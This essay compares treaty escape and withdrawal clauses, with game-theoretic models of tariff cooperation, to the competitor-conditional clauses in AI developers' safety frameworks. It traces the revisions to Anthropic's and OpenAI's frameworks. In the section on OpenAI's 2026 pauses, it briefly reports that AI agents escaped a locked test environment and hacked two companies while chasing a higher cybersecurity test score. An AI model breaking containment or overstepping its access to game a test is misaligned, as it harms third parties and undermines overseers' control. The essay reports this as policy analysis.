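# Escape and withdrawal clauses in trade and arms control agreements as precedents for AI safety policies

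## What escape and withdrawal clauses are

Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses let a government stop doing what it promised in an international agreement without breaking the law. An escape clause lets a party depart from a duty for a time while the agreement stays in force. A withdrawal clause lets a party leave the agreement, usually after notice. Both are ordinary parts of treaties. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found escape clauses in 19 percent of a sample of agreements and withdrawal clauses in 70 percent. Thirteen agreements, around 6 percent, had no escape clause, withdrawal clause or end date. States do withdraw from treaties, but not often. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, counts 1,546 withdrawals from the 5,416 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, all of them from 191 treaties.

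A clause that lets a party loosen its commitment when a rival breaks its own can make an agreement possible, because a government that fears being the only one to disarm, or to open its market, may refuse to sign without one. But a clause that is easy to use gives every party a lawful excuse not to comply, and parties that meant to keep their word have less reason to spend money on doing so. Helfer treats this as a problem of calibration: flexibility that comes too easily leads to self-serving use and a breakdown in cooperation, while overly strict conditions may prevent an agreement or push states to violate it openly when compliance becomes more burdensome.

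Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out the protections a company will apply when its models reach certain capabilities. Some frameworks contain competitor-conditional clauses, which make a commitment depend on what a rival does.

### How a treaty binds a state

A treaty binds a state because the state agreed to it. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets out the basic rules for how treaties work. Article 26 requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith, and Article 27 bars a government from using its domestic law to excuse a violation. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it, so a rival that doesn't join remains free to do what the treaty forbids its members.

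A state that consents to a treaty also consents to its conditions on leaving. Helfer (2012) explains in *Terminating Treaties* that an exit that ignores those conditions has no legal effect, so the state is still a party and may be in breach. Leaving can be even harder when a treaty has no withdrawal clause. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty without such a clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no party could withdraw, and the UN Secretary-General rejected the attempt on separate legal grounds.

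The Vienna Convention allows withdrawal from a treaty without an exit clause only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and then only on twelve months' notice. It also recognises a "fundamental change of circumstances" as a ground for leaving, but the change must be one the parties did not foresee, must undercut an essential basis of their consent, and must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. That test is hard to meet, so governments that want more freedom to leave have to write it into the treaty.

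### The prisoner's dilemma and repeated play

No world police force enforces these rules, so much depends on how the other parties respond to a state that cheats. This problem is usually compared to the prisoner's dilemma, a game for two players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* opens with two bank robbers in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each the same deal, under which confessing brings a lighter sentence whatever the other does. Both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

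Tariffs, which are taxes on imports, can have the same structure. Suppose two countries each get 3 if both keep trade open and 1 if both protect their industries. If only one protects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other country does, each gets 1 more by protecting (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both protect and both get 1. Warship building can have much the same structure, because each navy would like to be the only one still building.

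The incentives change if the two countries meet every year. If cheating this year means that both protect from then on, the cheat gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later year, so any government that gives the future reasonable weight does better by not cheating. According to LessWrong's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the lesson of computer tournaments of the repeated game is that a player should not cheat first, should retaliate against cheating, and should then forgive. Cooperation is harder to sustain when both players know which round is the last, because nobody can punish cheating in that round. Each then has a reason to cheat in the round before as well, and so on back to the first.

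Real governments also sometimes face domestic pressure that forces them to protect an industry, even though they would prefer to keep the agreement going. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) builds a formal model of trade agreements around this problem. If the other side permanently punishes every lapse, a single lapse ends an agreement that both sides still want.

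### GATT and the WTO

Trade law has the longest written record of clauses meant for that situation. Twenty-three countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, or GATT, in 1947. Its members promised each other to limit tariffs and open their markets in other ways, and trade lawyers call these promises concessions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the World Trade Organization?* reports that average tariffs fell from over 20 percent in 1947 to under 9 percent in 1994, by which time GATT had 128 members.

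GATT was an agreement with only an informal organisation around it. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which now has 166 members, took over in 1995 with broader rules and a firmer procedure for settling disputes. When a member loses a dispute and does not comply, the WTO does not collect fines, but it can permit the injured country to raise tariffs in return. This is a legal form of the punishment in the repeated game. The WTO's appeals body has had no judges since the last one's term ended in 2020, because the United States has blocked new appointments since 2017.

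### The main devices

GATT's Article XIX (text on the WTO's website) is the classic temporary escape clause. If unforeseen developments and a country's own concessions lead to a surge of imports that causes or threatens serious injury to domestic producers, the country may suspend the concession for as long as it needs to prevent or repair the injury. The resulting import restriction is called a safeguard measure. A commentator in Opinio Juris' *IL/IR Symposium* (2013) objected to calling such temporary relief an "escape". The term is still used, although it is a little misleading because the country stays inside the agreement.

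A general exception exempts certain conduct from a treaty obligation. Article XX of the GATT lets a member restrict trade when necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, as long as the measure is not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. The member does not have to face an emergency, and it can keep the restriction for as long as the reason for it lasts.

Withdrawal on notice is simpler. Under Article XXXI of GATT, any member can leave without giving a reason, six months after the UN Secretary-General receives its written notice. Arms control treaties tend to require more. Many contain a supreme interests clause, which permits withdrawal when a party decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The party has to state its reasons, but Helfer notes that under arms control treaties in general, the party itself usually decides whether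 the facts justify leaving.

Another party's breach can also release a state from a treaty, even if the treaty has no clause allowing this. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* covers material breach, meaning an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. The rules are stricter for treaties with more parties, where ending the treaty requires the agreement of every party except the one in breach.

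Finally, some agreements let a party raise its limit when a rival builds more weapons. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, capped the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan. Each could have 52,700 tons of submarines, for example. Under Article 21, if one of the three thought that new construction by a power outside the group materially affected its national security, it could notify the other two of the extra tonnage it required and build it. The other two could then make a proportionate increase.

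### Five features for comparing clauses

These devices differ in form, but the same five questions apply to each: what triggers it, who judges whether the trigger has been met, what a party loses by using it, how much notice the party must give, and whether the obligation resumes afterwards.

| Device and example | Trigger | Who judges | Cost of use | Notice | Does the duty return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
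| Temporary escape (GATT, Article XIX) | Import surge that causes or threatens serious injury | The importing country first; others can contest it | Affected exporters may suspend equivalent concessions | In writing, as early as practicable | Yes, once the need has passed |
| General exception (GATT, Article XX) | A listed aim, such as protecting health | The country first; others can contest it | None in the article | None in the article | The duty does not cover the measure while the conditions hold |
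| Withdrawal on notice (GATT, Article XXXI) | None | The leaving country | Loss of the agreement's benefits | Six months | Only if the country joins again |
| Suspension after breach (Vienna Convention, Article 60) | Material breach by another party | The injured party first; others can object | None in the article | Normally at least three months | Yes after suspension, no after termination |
| Rising limit (London, 1930, Article 21) | New warships of a power outside the limits | The party that wants to build | The other parties may build in proportion | Notification with reasons; no waiting period | No provision for it |

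The trigger is the event or finding that allows a party to use a clause. A clause is self-judging if the party that wants relief also decides whether the trigger has occurred, in which case the trigger's wording matters less. Article 21 of the London treaty is self-judging because it includes the phrase "in the opinion of that Party". GATT's Article XIX has no such words, so an exporting country can argue that the injury is not serious or that imports did not cause it.

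An invocation cost is what a party must give up or suffer when it uses a clause. Rosendorff and Milner argue that some cost is essential, since governments would otherwise invoke the clause all the time. If the cost is too high, a government under severe pressure will abandon the agreement instead. Under GATT, a government that invoked the escape clause had to compensate the exporting country, usually by lowering barriers elsewhere, or face retaliation of equal size.

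Notice periods are most commonly six or twelve months, but they vary widely. In examples from Huikuri (2023), a member can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, while the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. The Paris Agreement on climate change bars withdrawal for its first three years and then requires twelve months' notice, so the United States, which announced its departure in June 2017, remained a party until November 2020. Such delays give the other parties time to prepare or bargain, and remove most of what a state could gain by surprise.

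Whether the duty comes back depends partly on law. Under the Vienna Convention, termination ends the duty permanently. Suspension releases the parties only while it lasts, and they must not obstruct the treaty's resumption in the meantime. Trade law also limits how long a safeguard measure can last. The International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* gives the maximum as normally four years, or eight with an extension, and the country must relax the measure along the way. In practice, even a withdrawal can turn out to be temporary. The Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s and later returned.

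### Triggers at home and triggers in a rival's conduct

For the question about rivals, the most important difference between triggers is whether they depend on conditions inside the party that invokes the clause or on what a rival does. The standard example of the first kind is a steel industry in trouble. The imports come from abroad, but the trigger is the injury at home, and no foreign government need have done anything wrong. The second kind covers a rival that has broken the treaty, has left it, or never joined and is building freely. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes withdrawal clauses partly as insurance for a state against having to carry the burden without other members after they quit.

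A government knows the state of its own industry better than anyone else does, so when a clause depends on domestic conditions, the danger is that the government will exaggerate them. It may not know what a rival is doing, though. Shipyards are hard to hide, but much military research is not, so a party can invoke a clause in good faith over a threat that does not exist.

The two kinds of trigger also affect the other side differently. Rosendorff and Milner argue that, under domestic uncertainty, trading partners tolerate a temporary lapse because they may need the same indulgence later. This tolerance may not carry over when the trigger is an accusation, or when one party's relief immediately entitles the others to more weapons. A rival trigger can, however, deter cheating, which a domestic trigger cannot do. In the tariff example, the country that protects alone gets 4 only while the other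 stays open. If it knows that the other will respond at once, its expected payoff falls towards 1 and cheating becomes less attractive.

But this kind of deterrence works only if the rival values the other side's restraint enough to change its plans, and believes that the restraint will continue if it holds back. That is hard to believe when the clause is self-judging and can be invoked without penalty, because the party holding it can release itself whatever the rival does.

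## Clauses about competitors in AI developers' safety policies

A developer that holds back a dangerous model is at a disadvantage if its competitors carry on. An escape clause in a developer's safety framework is meant to deal with this by making an exception when a rival reaches a dangerous capability without the protections that the framework requires. METR, the non-profit that introduced the idea of a responsible scaling policy in 2023, suggested wording for such a clause that year. Holden Karnofsky proposed "escape clauses" by name in a 2024 paper on if-then commitments, the conditional promises that make up a safety framework.

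Anthropic and OpenAI adopted versions of this exception in their frameworks. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is vaguer. Under it, the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

### Footnote 17 in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, set capability thresholds and matching protections. One threshold was a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not immediately put the required protections in place for such a model, it had to find equally good interim measures. If it could not do that either, it would take the model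 out of use or delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security met the standard.

Anthropic's policy contains an exception in a footnote to the rule on changing the policy. It applies if another developer passes a threshold, or is "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent protections, and so creates a serious risk for the world. Anthropic might then lower the protections it requires of itself, reasoning that its own addition to the total risk would be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

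This trigger is loose because a forecast about a rival is enough to meet it, and Anthropic set no standard of evidence for such forecasts. The footnote also sets no minimum level of protection that Anthropic must keep.

The argument that one more careless developer adds little risk is strongest for misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will go to whichever model gives it, so strict rules at Anthropic achieve little once a rival offers an equally capable model without them. The argument is weaker for accidents, because every developer adds a separate chance of disaster. If two careless developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is 9.75 percent, almost twice the risk from one.

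### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a Critical capability creates a new kind of route. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It promises to have sufficient protections in place before it releases a model with High capability, and while it is still developing a model with Critical capability.

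Section 4.3, headed "Marginal risk", contains the clause about competitors. If another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections, OpenAI could adjust its own requirements in that area. It sets four conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
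- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its protections stronger than the rival's, and share information to back up that claim.

OpenAI can invoke the clause in its Preparedness Framework only after a rival has acted, so a forecast is not enough. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the blog post that announced the new version, mentions only a rival's release of a system, while the framework also covers a system that a rival has developed but not released. The post also omits the framework's promise to share information. The wider trigger may not matter much in practice, because an outsider would struggle to confirm anything about a rival's unreleased model.

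The duty to keep protections stronger than a rival's prevents two developers with the same clause from repeatedly weakening their protections in response to each other. But OpenAI has more freedom when the rival's protections are weaker. If the rival has none, the duty requires very little, and OpenAI's judgement about overall risk becomes the only real limit. That limit weakens too, because it is easier to argue that a second dangerous model changes little when one is already in circulation.

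Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI invoking this clause. Under section 4.2, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the protections for a planned release are sufficient. The group considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how other developers protect their models. The four conditions do not apply at this step, so OpenAI could take a careless rival into account in an ordinary release decision without formally lowering its requirements.

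### How Anthropic reversed its clause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote its policy as version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It added that the political climate had turned against regulation, and doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements. RAND, a research institute, had described its own highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but thought this would undermine their intent.

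Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry recommendations on its own. The policy presents this change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

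Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had a duty from the start but could be released from it if a rival was careless. Under version 3, the strictest duties begin only when Anthropic has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. If Anthropic could not tell what its rivals were doing, it previously had no good ground for relaxing its protections, whereas now the same uncertainty means that the strictest duties never start. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to determine whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

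Appendix A lists three scenarios:

- **Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed until it has one. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
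- **Competitors with strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does.
- **General upleveling.** A competitor has introduced a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

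A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of AI progress. In July Anthropic specified that a constant or slowing rate of progress does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Both promises to delay depend on this definition, so the change may make them apply later.

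The scenarios do not cover the case in which a single careless competitor is close behind. Suppose that Anthropic has built a highly capable model and that a rival with weak protections will have one in two months. Anthropic has no clear lead and cannot show that all its close competitors are careful, so it has no duty to delay, however careful the others are. Commercial pressure to hurry is also likely to be greatest in this situation.

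If Anthropic concludes that the risk from the industry's AI systems is high, and goes ahead partly because its own systems add relatively little to it, it must explain that reasoning in a public risk report. The report must compare Anthropic's models and protections with those of competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic did to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally decide whether to approve such a report. When the argument that Anthropic's systems add little risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's public mission, must also approve the report.

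Anthropic may also pause in cases that Appendix A does not cover. The company clarified this in April after readers questioned the wording of version 3.0, and the policy now states that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases (Anthropic, 2026). Competitors can rely on this statement less than they could on a promise.

The table compares the three texts by the five features introduced earlier. All of them are self-judging.

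| Feature | Anthropic, footnote 17 (2025) | OpenAI, section 4.3 (2025) | Anthropic, Appendix A (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent protections | A rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable protections | The duty to delay ends, or never starts, without a clear lead or strong evidence that all close rivals are careful |
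| Who judges | Anthropic's board, after consulting the Trust | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Cost of use | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation | Acknowledge the change, stay above the rival and share evidence | None for the lapse itself; a public explanation and extra approval if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Notice | Publication before the change takes effect; no minimum period | Public acknowledgement; no waiting period | None |
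| Does the duty return? | No provision | No provision | Yes, if one of the scenarios applies again |

### The dispute over the earlier promise

Critics and defenders of the rewrite disagree about whether version 2 was a unilateral promise. There is good textual evidence that it was. Version 2.2 opens by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections, and the sections on pausing contain no condition about competitors. Anthropic now describes the old commitment as one made "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

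That description is hard to reconcile with footnote 17, which is entirely about what other developers do. The board could also amend the policy at any time after consulting the Trust. In treaty terms, the policy is probably best read as a unilateral commitment with an escape clause, in which Anthropic bound itself without asking its rivals for anything in return but reserved the right to relax its protections if they were careless.

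Anthropic did not invoke that clause when it rewrote the policy, so it never had to show that the footnote's trigger had occurred. Its announcement did not accuse any rival of passing a threshold without protections. As late as July, Anthropic wrote that the situation in which one developer pauses while others race ahead had "not yet arisen", although it considered that situation likely enough to prepare for. Laws such as California's SB 53 now require developers to publish a safety framework, but a company that can rewrite its commitments with its own board's approval has little need to invoke an exception to them.

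### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026 for reasons unrelated to a competitor's protections. In July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have Critical cyber capabilities. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company should halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate protections.

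On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while some training of Astra continued under stricter security. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

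OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November that this time it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The August announcement contains no condition about rivals, either for stopping or for restarting.

These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a short time on its own. They are weaker evidence about long delays, because the first lasted two weeks and the second eleven days. By then, OpenAI's leaders were looking for a joint solution. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*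 (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that, at a staff meeting, chief executive Sam Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, though agreement might be difficult to reach.

It is unclear whether OpenAI will keep its own clause, which makes a careless competitor a reason to lower protections. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The August announcement included a plan to revise the framework, but nothing about the provision on marginal risk. As of 28 September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new practices, under which it would document the safety of each frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

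### Proposals for shared limits

An agreement among developers could reduce what each of them loses by holding back. Axios reports that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic publicly called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, which no other frontier lab had done. Staff at leading labs, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, later signed a statement about the pace of automated AI research. According to The Decoder, they asked for the means to slow down if necessary, rather than for a pause, arguing that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone.

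In November Pachocki suggested a way to measure such a limit. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies the measure as perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model's perplexity is *e* to the power of *L*, where *L* is its average loss per token (a word or part of a word), measured in natural logarithms. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

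Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes how each lab could adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross one until the lab's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The condition for moving on is therefore the lab's own progress in safety, whereas under OpenAI's 2025 clause a rival's failure can justify weaker protections.

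Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limiting how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient protections before passing each threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and as human capabilities increase. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to the same.

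In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, Downes (2026) objected to limits that can rise, calling the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This is too harsh if developers actually have to prove their protections before each step, but fair if they set the standard of proof themselves.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. It captures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses much of what makes current models capable. A lab could also game the measure. And a cap on loss would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could make their models more capable without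 crossing the limit.

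## Why an escape clause can hold an agreement together

In the earlier tariff example, the loss from permanent retaliation outweighs the gain of 1 from cheating. But that gain can be much larger in some years, for example when cheap imports threaten to close steelworks in a region that will decide an election. Rosendorff and Milner add this uncertainty to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They find that an agreement can last longer, and be worth more to both sides, if a government can depart from it temporarily by accepting a penalty.

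### Why a strict agreement breaks

In the model, two governments set their trade barriers in each period. If both comply with the agreement, each gets P. If neither complies, each gets N. If only one defects, it gets D and the other gets S. As in any prisoner's dilemma, D > P > N > S.

The gain from defecting is B = D − P. It depends on how hard domestic firms are pressing for protection, which changes at random from one period to the next. Each government knows how much pressure it faces now, but not how much the other faces, and neither can predict future pressure.

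Governments also care less about the future than about the present. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth today. If any defection ends the agreement permanently, the defector loses P − N in every later period. Those losses are worth (P − N) × δ/(1 − δ) today, so a government complies only when B is smaller than that. For the agreement to survive whatever pressure arises, this must hold even for the largest possible gain, max B, which gives the condition:

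δ > max B / (P − N + max B)

Suppose, as before, that a government gets 3 from cooperation, 1 from no agreement and 0 from being exploited. The gain from defecting is 1 in nine periods out of ten, but in the tenth a shock raises it to 10. Let δ be 0.8. A government that loses the agreement then gets 2 less in every later period, a loss worth 8 today (2 × 0.8/0.2). That is enough to deter it from defecting for a gain of 1, but not for a gain of 10. The agreement would survive only if δ were above 10/12, or about 0.83.

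So the first shock on either side ends the agreement. If the two countries' shocks are independent, at least one country has a shock in any given period with a probability of 19 percent, and the agreement lasts about five periods on average. The countries cannot threaten a harsher punishment, because the punishment is already permanent.

### Paying to depart

Rosendorff and Milner then give a government under pressure another option. The government can protect its industry for one period, pay a cost k for invoking the escape clause, and comply again in the next period, and the other side does not retaliate. Defecting without paying still ends the agreement permanently.

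What a government does depends on k and on a ceiling K, which is the most it would pay to keep the agreement:

- If B is smaller than k and no higher than K, the government complies.
- If B is at least as large as k, and k is no higher than K, it escapes and pays.
- If both B and k are above K, it defects.

A government gets the same protection today whether it uses the escape clause or defects. Defecting saves it k, the cost of using the clause, but forfeits the future benefits of the agreement. K is the value of k at which the saving equals the loss.

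In the example, neither government has a shock in 81 percent of periods, and each gets 3. In 9 percent, a given government escapes alone and gets 13, which is the usual 3 plus the gain of 10. In another 9 percent it complies while the other escapes, and gets 0. In the last 1 percent both escape and each gets 1. This averages 3.61 per period, minus k in the one period in ten when the government pays, or 3.61 − 0.1k. Without an agreement it would get 1. A government under pressure will therefore pay as long as k ≤ 4 × (2.61 − 0.1k), so K is about 7.46. (The formula in the paper's appendix would give about 9.4, because it does not discount the value of continued cooperation, which starts only in the next period.)

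The table shows the agreement's total value to each government, over all periods from today, at different costs. Having no agreement is worth 5.

| Invocation cost | What the governments do | Value to each |
|---|---|---|
| No clause | Comply until the first shock, which ends the agreement | 12.4 |
| 0.5 | Escape in every period | 2.5 |
| 2 | Escape only in a shock, then comply again | 17.1 |
| 7 | Escape only in a shock, then comply again | 14.6 |
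| 9 | Comply until the first shock, which ends the agreement | 12.4 |

If using the clause costs 0.5, a government comes out ahead even when it gains only the ordinary 1, so both governments use the clause all the time. Rosendorff and Milner describe an agreement with a very low-cost clause as stable but nearly empty. In this example, both governments would do better to drop the agreement, because each pays 0.5 a period to behave as if there were none. The agreement holds at any cost above 1 and up to 7.46. Above 7.46, a government in a shock would rather leave than pay, so the clause has no effect.

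Within the workable range, a lower cost is better. The cost has to exceed the ordinary gain from cheating, but anything beyond that is wasted, since in this model k is a loss that nobody else receives. If the other government received it as compensation, the average payoff would stay at 3.61 and governments could bear a higher cost.

With a cost of 2, the agreement is even worth more than perfect compliance (15), because a government that escapes in a shock gains 10 while its partner loses only 3. Rosendorff and Milner compare this to efficient breach in contract law, the theory that breaking a contract and paying damages is sometimes better for everyone than keeping it. But if the partner lost 20 each time, the clause would make both sides worse off on average, even if they always paid for using it.

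Impatient governments are also harder to hold to an agreement. Rosendorff and Milner write that an escape clause can sustain cooperation at any discount factor, as long as k does not exceed K. But K falls as governments care less about the future. In the example, it reaches 1 when δ is about 0.28. Below that, any cost a government would accept is too small to stop it from escaping in every period. The clause still helps a great deal, since the agreement needs a δ above 0.83 without it, but governments must still care somewhat about the future.

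### Agreeing on the cost

The governments have to agree on k, the cost of using the clause, before they know which of them will need it. In the model the two governments are identical, so they choose the cost that makes the agreement most valuable to both. Real countries differ, and Rosendorff and Milner expect a government that can resist industry lobbies to want a high cost and one easily captured by them to want a low cost.

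An escape clause may also make an agreement easier to reach. The political scientist James Fearon argued that governments bargain harder when they expect a deal to last, because they will have to live with its terms for longer. Rosendorff and Milner answer that an escape clause lowers the stakes, since a government that gets a poor deal in one sector can get some relief later. They add that many countries would not have signed GATT without its safeguards. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe GATT without them.

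There is some evidence that restrictions on escape also matter after an agreement is signed. In *Does Institutional Design Matter?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2016) find that unrestricted escape provisions make trade agreements less effective at raising trade, but that restrictions on escape more than offset this loss.

### Shorter punishments

Permanent retaliation is an extreme assumption, and an agreement without an escape clause does better if the parties forgive defections. In a 1995 book, Downs and Rocke treat GATT's weak enforcement as a way to cope with interest groups whose demands for protection come and go. In their model, a party that defects is punished for a limited number of periods, and then cooperation resumes. Uncertainty about domestic politics makes governments prefer shorter punishments.

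Brief retaliation works well in the example. Suppose that after any defection both countries protect for one period and then return to the agreement. The threat still deters a government from defecting for a gain of 1. A government in a shock defects and is punished, but the agreement survives and is worth about 16.3 to each side, compared with 12.4 under permanent retaliation. An escape clause is better than brief retaliation only if the penalty for using it is below about 3.4, so a clause with a badly set penalty can be worse than having no clause and forgiving quickly.

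Short punishments support only modest commitments. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate this with two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, two periods of punishment are enough to enforce a tariff cut of 5 percent. Even if the punishment never ends, the deepest cut they can enforce is 37.19 percent. As commitments deepen, a party's gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the agreement itself.

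The punishment works only if the cheat loses at least as much as it gained. As Downs and colleagues point out, this loss need not equal the harm to the other side. Likewise, in the example, a k just above 1 prevents needless use of the clause even though each use harms the partner by 3.

Downs and colleagues also warn against judging an agreement by how well its parties comply. They compare treaties to school orchestras that rehearse less without making more mistakes because they have switched to easier music. Governments likewise tend to sign treaties they expect to keep. An escape clause that nobody invokes may therefore be well designed, or the treaty may require very little.

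### Expiry and renegotiation

A new technology or a change in world prices can make an agreement permanently worse for one party, and a clause that gives relief for one period at a time does not fix that. Governments can instead limit how long the agreement lasts. Koremenos (2005), *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, treats finite duration as a form of insurance and predicts that governments use it more when they are more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less when it is burdensome. These predictions held up well in a random sample of agreements.

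In an earlier model, Koremenos (2001), *Loosening the ties that bind*, parties can renegotiate an agreement that they made without knowing how its gains would be divided. Renegotiation can correct a lopsided bargain, but it reopens questions that the parties had settled, and they may fail to agree again. Rosendorff and Milner think renegotiation is usually harder on the parties than an escape clause, which leaves the bargain as it is and temporarily changes only what one party has to do.

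### False claims of hardship

Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, examine what happens when a government can use an escape clause without giving anything up and no outsider can check how much political pressure it faces. In their model, as under GATT, a country promises a maximum tariff and may charge less. If an agreement sets one cap for normal times and a higher one for exceptional times, any government that wants a tariff above the normal cap will say that times are exceptional. It can then charge any tariff up to the higher cap, so the normal cap has no effect. Bagwell and Staiger prove that such a clause is never better than a single well-chosen cap.

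Using the clause has to hurt a government that does not need it. One way is to require a country that escapes to charge exactly the higher tariff, which would raise consumer prices more than a government under mild pressure wants. Another is to require a payment to the trading partner that rises with the tariff. Bagwell and Staiger show that, if governments are patient enough, such payments can lead them to choose the tariffs that are best for the two countries together. They also suggest that GATT's rules on compensation and retaliation may have served a similar purpose, although GATT never required cash payments.

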